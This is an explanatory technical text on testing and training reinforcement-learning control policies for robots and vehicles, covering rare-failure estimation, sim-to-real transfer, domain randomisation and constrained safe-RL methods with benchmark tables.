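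To estimate the crash rate, the team used a different reward. It penalises each crash by the product of two importance weights, so the penalty is largest for crashes that the test has made too rare. This pushes the network towards a test whose estimate has little random error. A test that causes more crashes can still give a misleading estimate. In one version, the network trained on runs generated by its own current choices. The share of crashes rose steadily, but the weighted estimate came out below the car's true crash rate. The final version collected its training runs with a fixed rule instead.

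The basic experiment used 400-metre drives on a simulated two-lane motorway. The car under test crashed about once in 6.3 million drives in ordinary traffic and about once in 310 in the difficult traffic. To estimate the crash rate to within 30%, ordinary testing took 190 million drives and the new method took an average of 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer.

The gain is smaller than the roughly 20,000-fold increase in crashes because the new method needed more crashes to reach the required precision. Multiplying drives by crash rates gives about 290 crashes for the new method and about 30 for ordinary testing. The new method needed more because its crashes had unequal weights and a few heavily weighted ones dominated the sum. As a check, the team also ran 234 million drives in ordinary traffic, and the weighted results agreed with them on the total and on the types and severity of crashes.

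Feng and colleagues then put a real Lincoln MKZ, running the open-source driving software Autoware, on two test tracks and fed it simulated traffic. Their estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. They estimated that ordinary testing would have needed 25 million and 21 million tests. These figures are the most striking in the paper and the hardest to check, because a physical car can't drive 25 million ordinary tests for comparison, and the error bar wouldn't reflect a kind of crash that didn't occur in the 156 tests. The agreement in simulation is good evidence that the method can work, but the simulations used different driving software in a different setting.

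### Splitting

Splitting, which began in particle physics, breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. It copies the runs that have come closest to failure, without changing the probabilities of the disturbances.

For the cart, closeness to failure is the safety margin b. Suppose testers choose six levels of b, the last of them zero, such that one run in ten reaches the first level, and one in ten of those that reach any level goes on to the next. They start 1,000 runs with random disturbances. About 100 reach the first level. The testers save the state in which each of these crossed it, and start 1,000 new runs from the saved states with fresh disturbances. They repeat this until they reach b = 0, and multiply the six fractions:

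p ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1/1,000,000

This takes 6,000 runs. Each fraction has a random error of about 9.5%, which gives the combined estimate an error of about 23% if the copies behave independently. Ordinary testing would need some 18 million runs for the same precision. In practice, the copies share ancestors, so the error is larger. *Subset sampling method*, in the documentation of the statistics library OpenTURNS, lists further drawbacks of one popular form of splitting: no simple formula gives its error, someone has to tune the levels, and it sometimes needs more runs than importance sampling.

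Splitting also depends on a score that falls gradually as failure approaches. Uesato and colleagues ruled out such methods for their humanoid because their only signal was whether it had fallen. Even with a good score, splitting helps find only some kinds of failure. If a brake cable snaps while the cart still has a 50-metre margin, the run jumps past most of the levels at once, and copying runs with small margins does not make such jumps more common.

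### Adaptive stress testing

An engineer fixing a policy may find one realistic example of a failure more useful than an estimate of the failure rate. In adaptive stress testing, a search algorithm, often an RL algorithm, chooses the disturbances at each step of a simulated run. It scores well if the policy fails, and better if the disturbances that led to the failure were likely.

The second condition makes the result useful. Suppose the cart receives a random, normally distributed push at every step, and that pushes adding up to nine standard deviations would drive it into the wall. A single push of nine standard deviations would cause the crash, as would nine successive pushes of one standard deviation each. The probability density of a push of z standard deviations is proportional to exp(−z²/2), so the series of small pushes is about e³⁶, or 4 × 10¹⁵, times as likely. A search that rewarded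 only the crash might return the single huge push, which is too unlikely to be worth guarding against.

Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* defines an objective c(X) for the search to minimise. If a run X does not fail, c(X) measures how far it stayed from failure, which guides the search towards failures. If X fails, c(X) is −p(X), where p(X) is the probability of the disturbances in that run, so the search looks for more likely failures. In practice, c(X) − λ·p(X), with a chosen λ, may be easier to optimise.

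Finding the most likely path to failure does not measure how often a policy fails. If its most likely failure has a probability of one in a billion, the policy may also have 10,000 other failures, each a tenth as likely, which would add up to one in a million. The search can also settle on a path that is more likely than similar paths but not the most likely overall.

These methods only need to run the controller and observe the result, so they work on a neural network as they would on any other program. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (2026) by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues brings such techniques from several fields into a common framework. A free version was already available when a talk at JuliaCon (2025), a conference on the programming language Julia, applied some of the book's algorithms to aircraft collision avoidance and showed how to connect them to existing controllers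 and simulators. Wider access to these tools makes it harder for a developer to justify random testing alone, but it does not improve the assumptions that go into them.

### What the estimates assume

Every failure rate in this section depends on the P(x) that the testers chose. If oil is on the cart's floor in one run in 200 instead of one in 1,000, the true crash rate is five in a million. The importance-sampling test would still give one in a million with an error of 10%, because the error bar covers only random sampling error. Testers can check how much this matters without running more tests by replacing P in the weights, so that each crash counts 1/2,000 instead of 1/10,000, and recalculating the rate. Feng and colleagues estimated P from large records of real driving, but they varied only the surrounding vehicles and the shape of the road, so their crash rates don't cover rain, fog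 or a failed sensor.

The simulator's accuracy matters more in these tests than in ordinary ones, because importance sampling, splitting and stress testing all push runs towards the limits of what the machine can do, where models are often least reliable. Some simulated crashes may be impossible on the real machine. Engineers can sometimes identify these false alarms by repeating the run on the real machine under safe conditions, but they have no comparable check for real failures that the simulator cannot produce.

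A search that finds no failure doesn't show that none exist. It also gives no upper bound on the failure rate, even after 3 million hours, because the algorithm chose the runs and may have missed the conditions that cause failure. The rule of three gives a bound only if the runs were drawn at random from P. Ruling out failure in a whole set of conditions takes a mathematical proof, which is possible for some policies.

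Importance sampling can correct for a condition that testers made too common or too rare, as long as they included it. A condition that nobody thought of has zero probability in both P and Q, so it never comes up in a test and adds nothing to the estimated failure rate, however often it occurs in use.

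## What does a policy do in conditions it was not trained on?

A neural network policy computes an action from any numbers it receives. If the cart meets a condition that the designers left out of training, the policy still commands an acceleration, and nothing in the command indicates that the condition is unfamiliar.

In the mildest case, each value is within its trained range but the combination is new. Suppose the cart's policy was trained with loads of up to 100 kg and on floors from dry to damp. A 95 kg load on the dampest floor is inside both ranges, but training may never have included the two together. A value can also lie beyond the trained range, such as a load of 150 kg. In other cases, the simulator may have no setting for the change. If a wheel seizes on one side, the real cart starts to turn, while the simulated cart can only roll straight.

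### How a network extrapolates

Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum or zero, whichever is larger. The network's output is therefore made of straight pieces joined at kinks. With enough pieces, it can follow a curve closely where it has training data, but far enough from that data there are no more kinks, and the output continues in a straight line.

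Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that a network's output becomes nearly linear sooner than the shape of the network alone requires. Moving away from the origin in any direction, the slope of the output approaches a constant, and the remaining difference shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. The proof assumes an infinitely wide two-layer network, trained on squared errors by gradient descent in infinitesimally small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, a straight line explained more than 99% of the variation in the predictions outside the training data.

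Suppose a network has learned the cart's stopping distance, v²/10, from speeds of up to 10 m/s. At 10 m/s the curve rises by 2 metres for each extra metre per second. If the network continues at that slope, it predicts a stopping distance of 30 metres at 20 m/s, but the cart needs 40. A cart that starts braking 30 metres from the wall hits it at 10 m/s.

Xu and colleagues also found that a ReLU network can extrapolate a linear function correctly everywhere if its training data extend in every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when one input stayed constant during training. Networks of tanh units, whose output levels off at both ends, extrapolated well only when the function they were learning had the same shape.

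The theorem is about fitting a known function, so it applies to RL policies only by analogy. It also doesn't cover a common case in which the network doesn't extrapolate. When there is oil on the floor, the cart's policy still receives ordinary distances and speeds, so it brakes as if the floor were dry.

Designers can sometimes prevent extrapolation by limiting a policy's inputs to the range it was trained on. *HLO-AMP* (2026) describes a box-carrying robot that does this by replacing distant box and goal positions with values from within that range. When the testers doubled the ranges of starting and goal positions, the robot still succeeded in 82.1% of runs within 40 seconds, less than six percentage points below its usual rate. This works because a robot should walk towards a distant box in much the same way as towards a fairly distant one. It would not work for the cart's speed, because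 a policy that received 10 m/s when the cart was really moving at 20 m/s would brake far too late.

### The gap between simulator and reality

Even a policy that stays within its simulated range can encounter conditions on the real machine that it was not trained on. Friction varies with dirt and moisture, and simulators simplify what happens when a foot or gripper touches a surface. Wear changes a machine's behaviour over months, and noisy sensors give the policy wrong inputs. *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025) lists errors in a drone's assumed mass, thrust and battery voltage as causes of a steady difference between expected and actual thrust.

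A delayed response can also use up a safety margin. In that paper's simulations, a controller that tracked only the drone's desired orientation responded about 200 milliseconds late, and adding the desired rotation rate almost eliminated the lag. At 10 m/s, the cart travels 2 metres in 200 milliseconds, which is its entire margin when it is 12 metres from the wall.

Measuring the real machine more carefully helps, but *Reticulating Splines*, a blog post on simulation-based control, points out a limit. Expensive robots usually run with their low-level controllers switched on, for safety. Suppose the machine follows x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k) and its controller always applies u(k) = K·x(k). The recorded motion then depends only on A + B·K, and for any matrix E,

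(A − E·K) + (B + E)·K = A + B·K

so many different machines would produce the same record. If the cart always brakes in proportion to its speed, for example, the data can't distinguish strong brakes on a low-drag floor from weak brakes on a high-drag floor. Varying the actions helps to separate the two.

Fitting a physical parameter to recorded data doesn't always give a value accurate enough to train a policy on. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, recorded a simulated two-legged robot under 20 different policies and fitted the ground's friction coefficient to the data. The fit gave 0.89, but the true value was 0.25, and a policy trained with the fitted value failed every test on that ground.

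### Randomising the simulator

If designers can't find the right parameters, they can train for many possible values. This is called domain randomisation:

1. List the parameters that may differ on the real machine, such as mass, friction and motor strength.
2. Choose a range for each.
3. At the start of every simulated run, draw a value from each range.
4. Adjust the policy to raise its average reward over all these runs.

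*Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies a drone's thrust and inertia by up to 10% either way during training, applies random forces of up to 10% of its weight, and adds noise to the sensor readings. Such randomisation can be essential. In *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025), a policy for a shape-changing drone failed both in a second simulator and on the real drone when it was trained without randomisation.

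A policy that has to be safe across a range of conditions must be more cautious, which makes it slower. If the cart's braking limit varies between 2.5 and 5 m/s² and the policy can't observe it, the cart must always brake as if the limit were 2.5 to be sure of stopping safely. On the 20-metre run to the wall, it can then reach only 8.2 m/s instead of 10, and it takes 4.9 seconds instead of 4.0, even on a dry floor. Training with randomisation still maximises average performance, so the policy may not learn this caution if slippery floors are rare in the simulator.

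Dai and colleagues compared several ways of preparing their 19 kg robot for a 15 kg load and for slippery ground. The table shows each method's success rate in simulation, averaged over three training runs.

| Training method | 15 kg load | Friction of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow ranges (load up to 3 kg, friction 0.4 to 1.2) | 3% | 54% |
| Wide ranges (load up to 20 kg, friction 0.05 to 1.5) | 0% | 0% |
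| Wide ranges plus online adaptation | 70% | 95% |
| Load and friction fitted to recorded data | 96% | 0% |
| Retraining in a learned model of the new conditions | 97% | 99% |

In the second row, the robot kept its balance by crouching so low that it walked on its knees. The task required upright walking, so Dai and colleagues counted this as failure, which is why the row shows zeros. This is safer than toppling backwards under the load, as the robot did in the first row, but an operator who needs the robot to walk normally would probably narrow the ranges again.

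### Training against an adversary

Some designers use a search like adaptive stress testing during training. A second network, the adversary, applies pushes or changes the physics, and earns reward when the policy does badly. Training alternates between improving the policy against the current adversary and improving the adversary against the current policy. Designers must limit the adversary, because no policy can withstand unlimited force. If the adversary can accelerate the cart towards the wall at up to 1 m/s², the cart's guaranteed braking falls to 4 m/s², and it may need 12.5 metres instead of 10 to stop from 10 m/s.

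A gentler approach makes difficult conditions more common in training without using only the worst ones. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, create many versions of the simulator and give version k a weight proportional to

ρ(k)·exp(−β·h(k))

where ρ(k) is its original share and h(k) is the future reward that the policy can expect in it. With β = 0, this is ordinary randomisation. With β = 0.5, a version in which the policy expects three points less than in another gets about 4.5 times its weight. A cap on how far the weights may move from the original shares determines β. Their method, RAPO, also skews the predicted outcomes within each run towards bad ones.

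Kim and Sreenath tested it on a simulated drone carrying a load on a cable. In training, the load weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to 0.5 metres long. To test it outside this range, they doubled the maximum load weight, the maximum cable length and the range of random disturbances.

| Training method | Error in familiar conditions | Error outside the range | Crashes outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
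| Ordinary RL | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| Randomisation | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| Only the lowest-scoring runs (EPOpt) | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| Separate adversary (RARL) | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

In familiar conditions, EPOpt made the drone 21% less accurate and the separate adversary made it 12% less accurate. RAPO barely reduced accuracy but needed more computation. The crash rates are uncertain. Kim and Sreenath report 20 runs, which can't produce a rate of 12% or 16%, and no crashes in 20 runs rules out only crash rates above about 14%. The error figures also exclude the runs that crashed.

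### Estimating the conditions while running

A policy that can tell a dry floor from an oiled one doesn't have to walk on both as if they were oiled. Rapid motor adaptation, which Kumar and colleagues introduced for legged robots in 2021, has two training stages. First, the policy learns to walk in simulation using a short code computed from the true load, friction and other hidden conditions. Then a second network learns to estimate that code from the robot's recent sensor readings and actions. The real robot uses this estimate because it has no access to the true conditions.

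One step of full braking slows the cart by 0.5 m/s on a dry floor and by 0.25 m/s on an oiled one, so with accurate sensors one step is enough to detect the oil. But if the cart is travelling at 10 m/s and first brakes 10 metres from the wall, it is already 10 metres too close to stop in time on oil. It would have to test its brakes earlier, but the policy has no incentive to learn this in the first training stage because it is given the true conditions from the start.

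In Dai and colleagues' table, adaptation with the same wide ranges raised success from 0% to 95% on the slippery ground. Under the heavy load, success reached 70%, with large differences between training runs. They argue that severe disturbances make the hidden conditions hard to infer from past readings, though they were also promoting their own method.

That method, the last row of the table, adapts the walking policy before the robot is deployed. The robot collects about 30 minutes of data in the new conditions under 20 policies. A network learns from these data to predict the robot's motion, and the walking policy then trains further in simulations run with this network. The simulated runs have to be short because prediction errors accumulate. When Dai and colleagues lengthened them from 2 to 20 seconds, success on slippery ground fell from 94% to 13%. With 2-second runs, the real robot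 succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on an oiled plastic sheet, where the original policy had failed every time. However, someone has to know about the new condition in advance and operate the robot in it for half an hour.

The drone policy in *RAPTOR* (2025) uses a network with memory to adapt within seconds. In training, each drone's four propellers behaved identically, but the policy flew a real drone with four different propellers, some two-bladed and some three-bladed. It also coped with wind gusting to 10 m/s and recovered when a poke tilted the drone by more than 90 degrees. This is good evidence that a policy can sometimes handle a change that was absent from its simulator. A likely reason is that a weak propeller affects the drone's motion much as a steady sideways push would, so the policy can correct for it without identifying the cause.

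### Tests beyond the trained range

An early systematic comparison came from Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They took six simulated tasks and gave each a default setting, a range around it, and extreme values outside that range. These are the success rates of PPO, a widely used RL algorithm:

| Task | Default setting | Within the range | Beyond the training conditions |
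|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Two-legged runner | 97% | 95% | 39% |
| One-legged hopper | 86% | 40% | 10% |
| Driving a car up a hill | 100% | 84% | 90% |
| Average of all six tasks | 78% | 71% | 48% |

The last column combines three tests, two of which used policies trained only at the default setting, so it shows a larger fall than it would for policies trained on a range of settings. The car did better in that column because many of the extreme settings made the task easier by combining a light car with a strong push.

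Two methods designed for changing conditions did not reliably help. EPOpt raised PPO's average in the last column to 59%, but mostly failed to learn when combined with another algorithm. RL², which uses a policy with memory intended to adapt, was hard to train. Ordinary training on varied conditions was the safer choice in 2018. It also gave the runner shorter, stiffer strides, which made it slower but harder to knock over.

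*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of testing to more than 60 tasks, with disturbances to the policy's observations, its actions and the environment's response. Performance fell quickly as noise increased, especially for policies trained without noise. A simulated four-legged robot did worse with false sensor readings chosen by a language model than with uniform random noise.

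More recent tests on individual robots show that the type of change matters as much as its size. *HLO-AMP* tested its box-carrying robot well beyond its training ranges. Stronger pushes reduced performance the least, although the robot dropped the box more often. Heavier boxes reduced it more, mainly because they demanded more than the motors could deliver, which training cannot change. Boxes of unfamiliar dimensions reduced it the most because they changed how the robot had to grip. In *TACT-ful* (2026), a simulated humanoid on uneven terrain succeeded in 50% of runs with 15 kg at the pelvis and about 37% with 20 kg, a load close to the edge of its training conditions.

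A policy that loses little performance in simulation can still fail completely on the real machine. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared ordinary randomisation, which varies properties such as the simulated robot's mass and friction, with a method that disturbs the joint torques during training. In simulation, unfamiliar conditions lowered the randomised policy's success rate by only 4.6 percentage points. On a real gym mat 6 cm thick, the robot fell with every randomised policy but crossed with every policy trained with disturbed torques. This is probably because a soft surface affects the joints in ways that changing mass or friction does not reproduce.

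### Gradual or abrupt?

Success rates often decline gradually, but the change for a single machine in a given situation can be abrupt. Suppose the cart is travelling at 10 m/s and always starts full braking 12 metres from the wall. With a braking limit of 4.2 m/s², it stops 10 centimetres short. With a limit of 4.0 m/s², it hits the wall at 2 m/s. If the cart starts braking from many different distances and speeds, each combination has its own minimum braking limit, and the success rate over all of them falls smoothly as the brakes weaken. A gradual decline in the success rate therefore doesn't mean that an operator will get a warning before a crash.

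The training method also affects how quickly performance falls outside the trained range. Kim and Sreenath trained a simulated two-legged walker with its mass, inertia, friction and motor strength between 80% and 120% of normal, and tested it between 50% and 150%. With ordinary RL, performance collapsed soon after leaving the trained range. Randomisation slowed the decline, and with RAPO performance fell only a little. However, they changed only one parameter at a time. *Reticulating Splines* describes a result from control theory that a system can appear stable under each error alone and still become unstable when several occur together.

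### Can training be broad enough?

On the optimistic view, a policy trained in varied enough conditions needs no separate safeguard. The results with mismatched propellers and the walker's small decline under RAPO support this claim. Designers don't have to foresee every fault if they train the policy on enough disturbances that affect the motion in similar ways. When a machine fails, they can add the condition to the simulator and train again. *Reticulating Splines* describes this cycle with some irony, but concedes that it has worked well so far.

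The opposing argument is that the range always ends somewhere, and nobody knows exactly where the policy stops working. Even if the ranges are wide enough that each of ten independent conditions stays within its range in 99% of runs, about one run in ten still has at least one condition outside. The point where the policy stops working also depends on the combination of conditions, so testing the load and the friction separately doesn't locate it. Extending the range can also make the policy slower or less accurate in ordinary use, unless it can identify the conditions in time.

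The experiments suggest that broad training makes failures rarer, but they are far too small to justify removing the guards. The best result on the real two-legged robot was five successes in five trials, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. To justify relying on training alone for a machine that can injure someone, developers would need the millions of failure-free hours calculated from the rule of three, in conditions that match the machine's actual use.

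## Can safety limits be built into training?

Designers can change the training objective to account for harm as well as performance. Training in more varied conditions doesn't change the objective, so the policy will still take a risky action if it earns more reward on average.

### A penalty in the reward

The simplest way is to define a cost c(x, u), usually 1 for a step that breaks a constraint and 0 for any other step, and subtract it from the reward:

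r(x, u) − λ·c(x, u)

λ is the number of points subtracted for each violation. The delivery robot gains one point per trip by cornering fast but tips over on one fast trip in 200, so slow cornering is the better policy only if λ is above 200. This threshold shifts during training because the fall rate changes with the policy.

No calculation before training converts a desired level of safety into the right penalty weight λ (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). If λ is too small, the policy is unsafe, and if it is too large, the policy may learn nothing useful. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) found that the usable range can be narrow. In its experiment, a simulated four-legged robot earned rewards for running in a wide circle and penalties for leaving a narrower safe zone. With λ = 1 the robot incurred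 massive penalties, and with λ = 5 it avoided them but never learned to earn any reward.

A penalty weight that suits one task may not suit another. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight fixed weights between 0.3 and 1,000 in five simulated tasks to find the largest that still left more than 75% of the reward earned without a penalty. That weight was 1 in one task, 10 in two and 30 in the other two.

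### Setting a budget instead of a price

In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the designer chooses how much harm is acceptable and leaves the penalty to the algorithm. The problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J(π) is the policy's expected total reward, J_C(π) is its expected total cost, and d is the budget. If a fall costs 1, a budget of 0.001 per trip allows an average of one fall in 1,000 trips. Several kinds of harm can each have their own cost and budget.

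Some versions discount future costs in the same way as future rewards. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a crash 50 seconds into a run counts less than 1% as much as a crash at the start. Ray and colleagues avoid this by adding up the undiscounted costs over an episode, which is one run of fixed maximum length.

Linear programming can solve a CMDP exactly if the number of states is small and the designer knows how the system moves between them. The best policy may have to choose between actions at random, as Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*. For example, the delivery robot can use up its budget exactly by cornering fast on one trip in five, picked at random. This satisfies the constraint, but each fast trip is still as dangerous as before.

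### The Lagrangian method

A neural network policy is too complex for linear programming. The Lagrangian method goes back to a penalty but adjusts its size during training:

1. Run the current policy and estimate J_C from the recorded costs.
2. Change the policy to raise J(π) − λ·J_C(π).
3. Update the penalty: λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)).
4. Repeat.

The step size η is positive, so the penalty grows while the policy is over budget and shrinks while it is under. Taking the maximum with zero keeps λ from becoming negative, because a negative λ would reward harm.

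Suppose the delivery robot's budget is 0.001 falls per trip, η is 15,000, λ starts at zero, and the policy adapts fully to each new λ. Fast cornering causes 0.005 falls per trip, so λ rises by 60 each round and reaches 240 after four rounds. The penalty for a fall is now more than 200 points, so the robot starts to corner slowly. It stops falling, and λ drops by 15 each round. Three rounds later λ is 195, and the robot corners fast again. From then on it corners fast in one round in five. Its average over many rounds is one fall in 1,000 trips, which meets the budget. But if training stops at a fast round, the finished policy falls five times as often as the budget allows.

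Real policies change more gradually, but the cost often still swings above and below the limit, partly because λ adds up past errors, like the integral part of a PID controller. Some researchers therefore add the proportional and derivative parts. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) estimates the disturbances that affect the cost, and reports less oscillation than either the integral-only or the PID version, though only in simulation.

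Starting with a large λ doesn't solve the problem. When Achiam and colleagues started from 1,000 in their simplest tasks, the policies kept to the limit but sometimes earned much less reward. Even if λ later falls to a suitable value, the policy may then learn a behaviour that requires a higher one. In the circle task, the four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run after about 350 updates, and the cost then rose faster than λ could adjust.

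### Constrained policy optimisation

The method that Achiam and colleagues proposed, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), calculates the penalty afresh at every update. It also limits how far the policy may change in one update, because the recorded runs only predict the effects of small changes well. Let Δ be the change to the network's numbers θ. An update with one constraint works as follows:

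1. Run the current policy and estimate two gradients: g, the direction in which reward rises fastest, and b, the direction in which cost rises fastest.
2. Find the Δ that maximises g·Δ while keeping the predicted cost within budget, J_C + b·Δ ≤ d, and the change in behaviour below a limit δ.
3. If no such Δ exists, because the policy is already too far over budget, choose a step that only reduces the cost.
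4. Check the proposed step against the recorded runs and shorten it until the estimates satisfy both limits.

The change in behaviour is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a number that grows as the old and new policies' action probabilities move apart. Achiam and colleagues proved that an exact update from a policy within budget leads to a cost of at most

d + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from following the new policy instead of the old one for one step. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 1,400·ε. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative unless ε is below about 0.07. The practical algorithm also approximates the exact update, so the bound doesn't strictly apply to it.

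Despite approximation errors, constrained policy optimization (CPO) kept the cost close to its limit in the experiments, and more steadily than the Lagrangian method. The researchers also added a safety margin by penalizing the policy for the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon, as well as for being in one. This almost completely made up for the errors.

### What an average cost allows

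A policy can meet a limit on mean cost per episode and still occasionally cause severe damage. Suppose a policy has a cost of 0 in 99 episodes and 100 in one. Its mean cost is 1, which meets a limit of 2 and equals the mean for a policy with a cost of 1 in every episode. If a cost of 1 is a scratch and a cost of 100 is a wrecked machine, few operators would consider the two policies equally safe.

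Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages only the worst outcomes. For the worst 5% of these 100 episodes, it is

(100 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0)/5 = 20

A CVaR limit of 2 would therefore rule out this policy but allow the one that costs 1 every time. It would also allow a policy that wrecks the machine in one episode in 1,000, because the worst 5% of those episodes, 50 in all, would have a total cost of 100, an average of 2. Using a smaller share of the worst episodes would rule out that policy too, but would leave fewer episodes to learn from. Even at 5%, only one episode in 20 contributes directly to the estimate.

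A chance constraint instead limits the probability that the total cost exceeds some value. It treats a cost just above that value the same as one a hundred times higher.

The strictest option is to impose the constraint at every state, so that safe behaviour in other states can't offset a violation. The cost function must then penalise leaving the safe set, not just colliding. When the cart is 12 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, one step of full acceleration makes a crash unavoidable. A constraint on the margin, b ≥ 0, forbids that step, but a constraint on collisions alone permits it.

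*Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a method for self-driving cars, trains a network to give each state its own λ. In theory, λ is zero where the constraint has no effect, finite on the boundary of the safe set, and infinite where no action can satisfy the constraint. For the cart, these cases correspond to b > 0, b = 0 and b < 0. A network can't output infinity, so the method treats any value above a chosen threshold as infinite. Whether the policy stays within the limit in a state it has never visited still depends on how both networks generalise. Kushwaha and colleagues note that designers often enforce such hard limits outside the learned policy.

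### Benchmark results

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) was the first widely used set of simulated tasks for comparing these methods. A robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards, and the layout changes at the start of every episode. Ray and colleagues counted unsafe steps and allowed an average of 25 per 1,000-step episode. The table gives averages over 18 tasks as percentages of the values for PPO, which was trained with no penalty for unsafe steps. TRPO is similar to PPO, and CPO extends TRPO.

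| Algorithm | Reward | Cost above the limit after training | Cost per step throughout training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PPO with the Lagrangian method | 24.0% | 2.6% | 24.5% |
| TRPO with the Lagrangian method | 33.1% | 1.8% | 26.5% |
| CPO | 78.4% | 59.3% | 64.6% |

The Lagrangian methods came close to the limit but lost most of the reward. With the four-legged robot, they earned 0% and 5% of PPO's reward, so they did almost none of the task. CPO exceeded the limit in nearly every task, unlike in the 2017 results. Ray and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors in harder tasks, but they had also left out the extra penalty for predicted danger.

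The last column matters if the robot learns on real hardware. Even if a run met the limit exactly throughout 10 million training steps, 250,000 of those steps would be unsafe. Ray and colleagues explain that an agent trained with a standard model-free method that discards old data must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

Later benchmarks, including *GUARD* (2023), built on Safety Gym. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, added robots and tasks and compared 16 algorithms. Their published results for single robots include 20 navigation tasks and six tasks with a speed limit. Counting the tasks in which the final policy exceeded its cost limit gives:

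| Algorithm | Navigation tasks over the limit | Speed tasks over the limit | Average navigation reward relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 20 of 20 | 6 of 6 | 100% |
| PPO with the Lagrangian method | 6 of 20 | 1 of 6 | 36% |
| TRPO with the Lagrangian method | 12 of 20 | 2 of 6 | 64% |
| PPO with a PID-adjusted penalty | 11 of 20 | 0 of 6 | 30% |
| CPO | 12 of 20 | 0 of 6 | 67% |

Some of these policies exceeded the limit by only a few per cent, and others by more than 100%. The speed tasks were much easier, and on these the Lagrangian version of PPO reduced costs by 98% and reward by 45%. The navigation tasks involve more randomness, and costs fluctuated more during training. Ji and colleagues found that the PID-adjusted penalty led to fewer strongly unsafe periods in training than the ordinary Lagrangian method, but the final policies still exceeded the limit on 11 navigation tasks.

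### Filtering actions during training

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, correct unsafe actions during training and also penalise the policy for proposing them. They use a control barrier function h, which in their navigation task is the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall. The filter limits the speed of approach to α·h, where α is a chosen constant. Each training step works as follows:

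1. The policy proposes a velocity.
2. If the velocity would bring the robot towards the obstacle too fast, the filter replaces it with the nearest permitted one.
3. The simulator carries out the filtered velocity.
4. The policy receives its usual reward minus a penalty, which grows with the size of the correction.

Suppose α is 1 per second and the robot is 1 metre from an obstacle. If the policy proposes moving straight towards it at 1.5 m/s, the filter reduces this to 1 m/s. The penalty has one term for exceeding the permitted speed, which is 0.5 in this case, and another for the distance between the proposed and filtered velocities, which is about 0.63 with the navigation task's constants. The task multiplies their sum by 100, a factor the designer still has to choose. However, the policy receives this penalty well before a collision, so it can learn about the danger more easily than it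 would from rare crashes.

The team trained a simulated point robot with and without each component and tested the policies in 1,000 random layouts:

| Training | Success with the filter still on | Success without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

When tested without the filter, a policy trained with only the filter did worse than one that had never had it, presumably because the filter had hidden the consequences of its unsafe proposals. The penalty accounts for nearly all of the success without a filter. Training with both the filter and the penalty gave a success rate of 92.7%, against 91.9% with the penalty alone, a difference within the random error of 1,000 tests. With random disturbances to the motion, the combination succeeded more often, at 91.7%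 against 87.6%. The filter also prevented violations during training and sped up learning, but removing it from the best policy raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%.

Yang and colleagues then trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and ran them on the real machine without a filter. They argue that noisy sensor estimates and limited onboard computing make a runtime filter hard to use on it. When an operator's command would have driven the robot into an obstacle, the robot changed its velocity to avoid the collision. It also climbed 14 cm steps made of wooden pallets, concrete stairs outdoors and 30 cm steps, all without seeing the stairs. With a policy trained without the barrier terms, the robot caught its feet on the 30 cm steps and stumbled. These runs show that the behaviour can carry over to hardware, but they don't show how reliably, because there are no success rates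 over repeated trials.

The barrier for avoiding obstacles treats the robot as a point whose velocity can change instantly. Kim warns about this simplification, since a real humanoid has momentum. The policy is trained in a full physics simulation, so it can learn to allow for some of the effects of momentum, but the mathematical guarantee covers only the simplified robot with its filter switched on.

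Other researchers keep the filter after training, though this choice is still disputed. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, use one for a simulated four-legged robot both during and after training. Several networks predict whether the robot will stay upright over the next steps, and the filter uses a conditional value at risk (CVaR) of their predictions, which gives weight to the most pessimistic ones. *SAFTER* (2026) lets the training algorithm calculate how the filter will alter each action, so the policy can account for the change. It reports strong results when the layout of the surroundings changes, both in simulation and in the real world.

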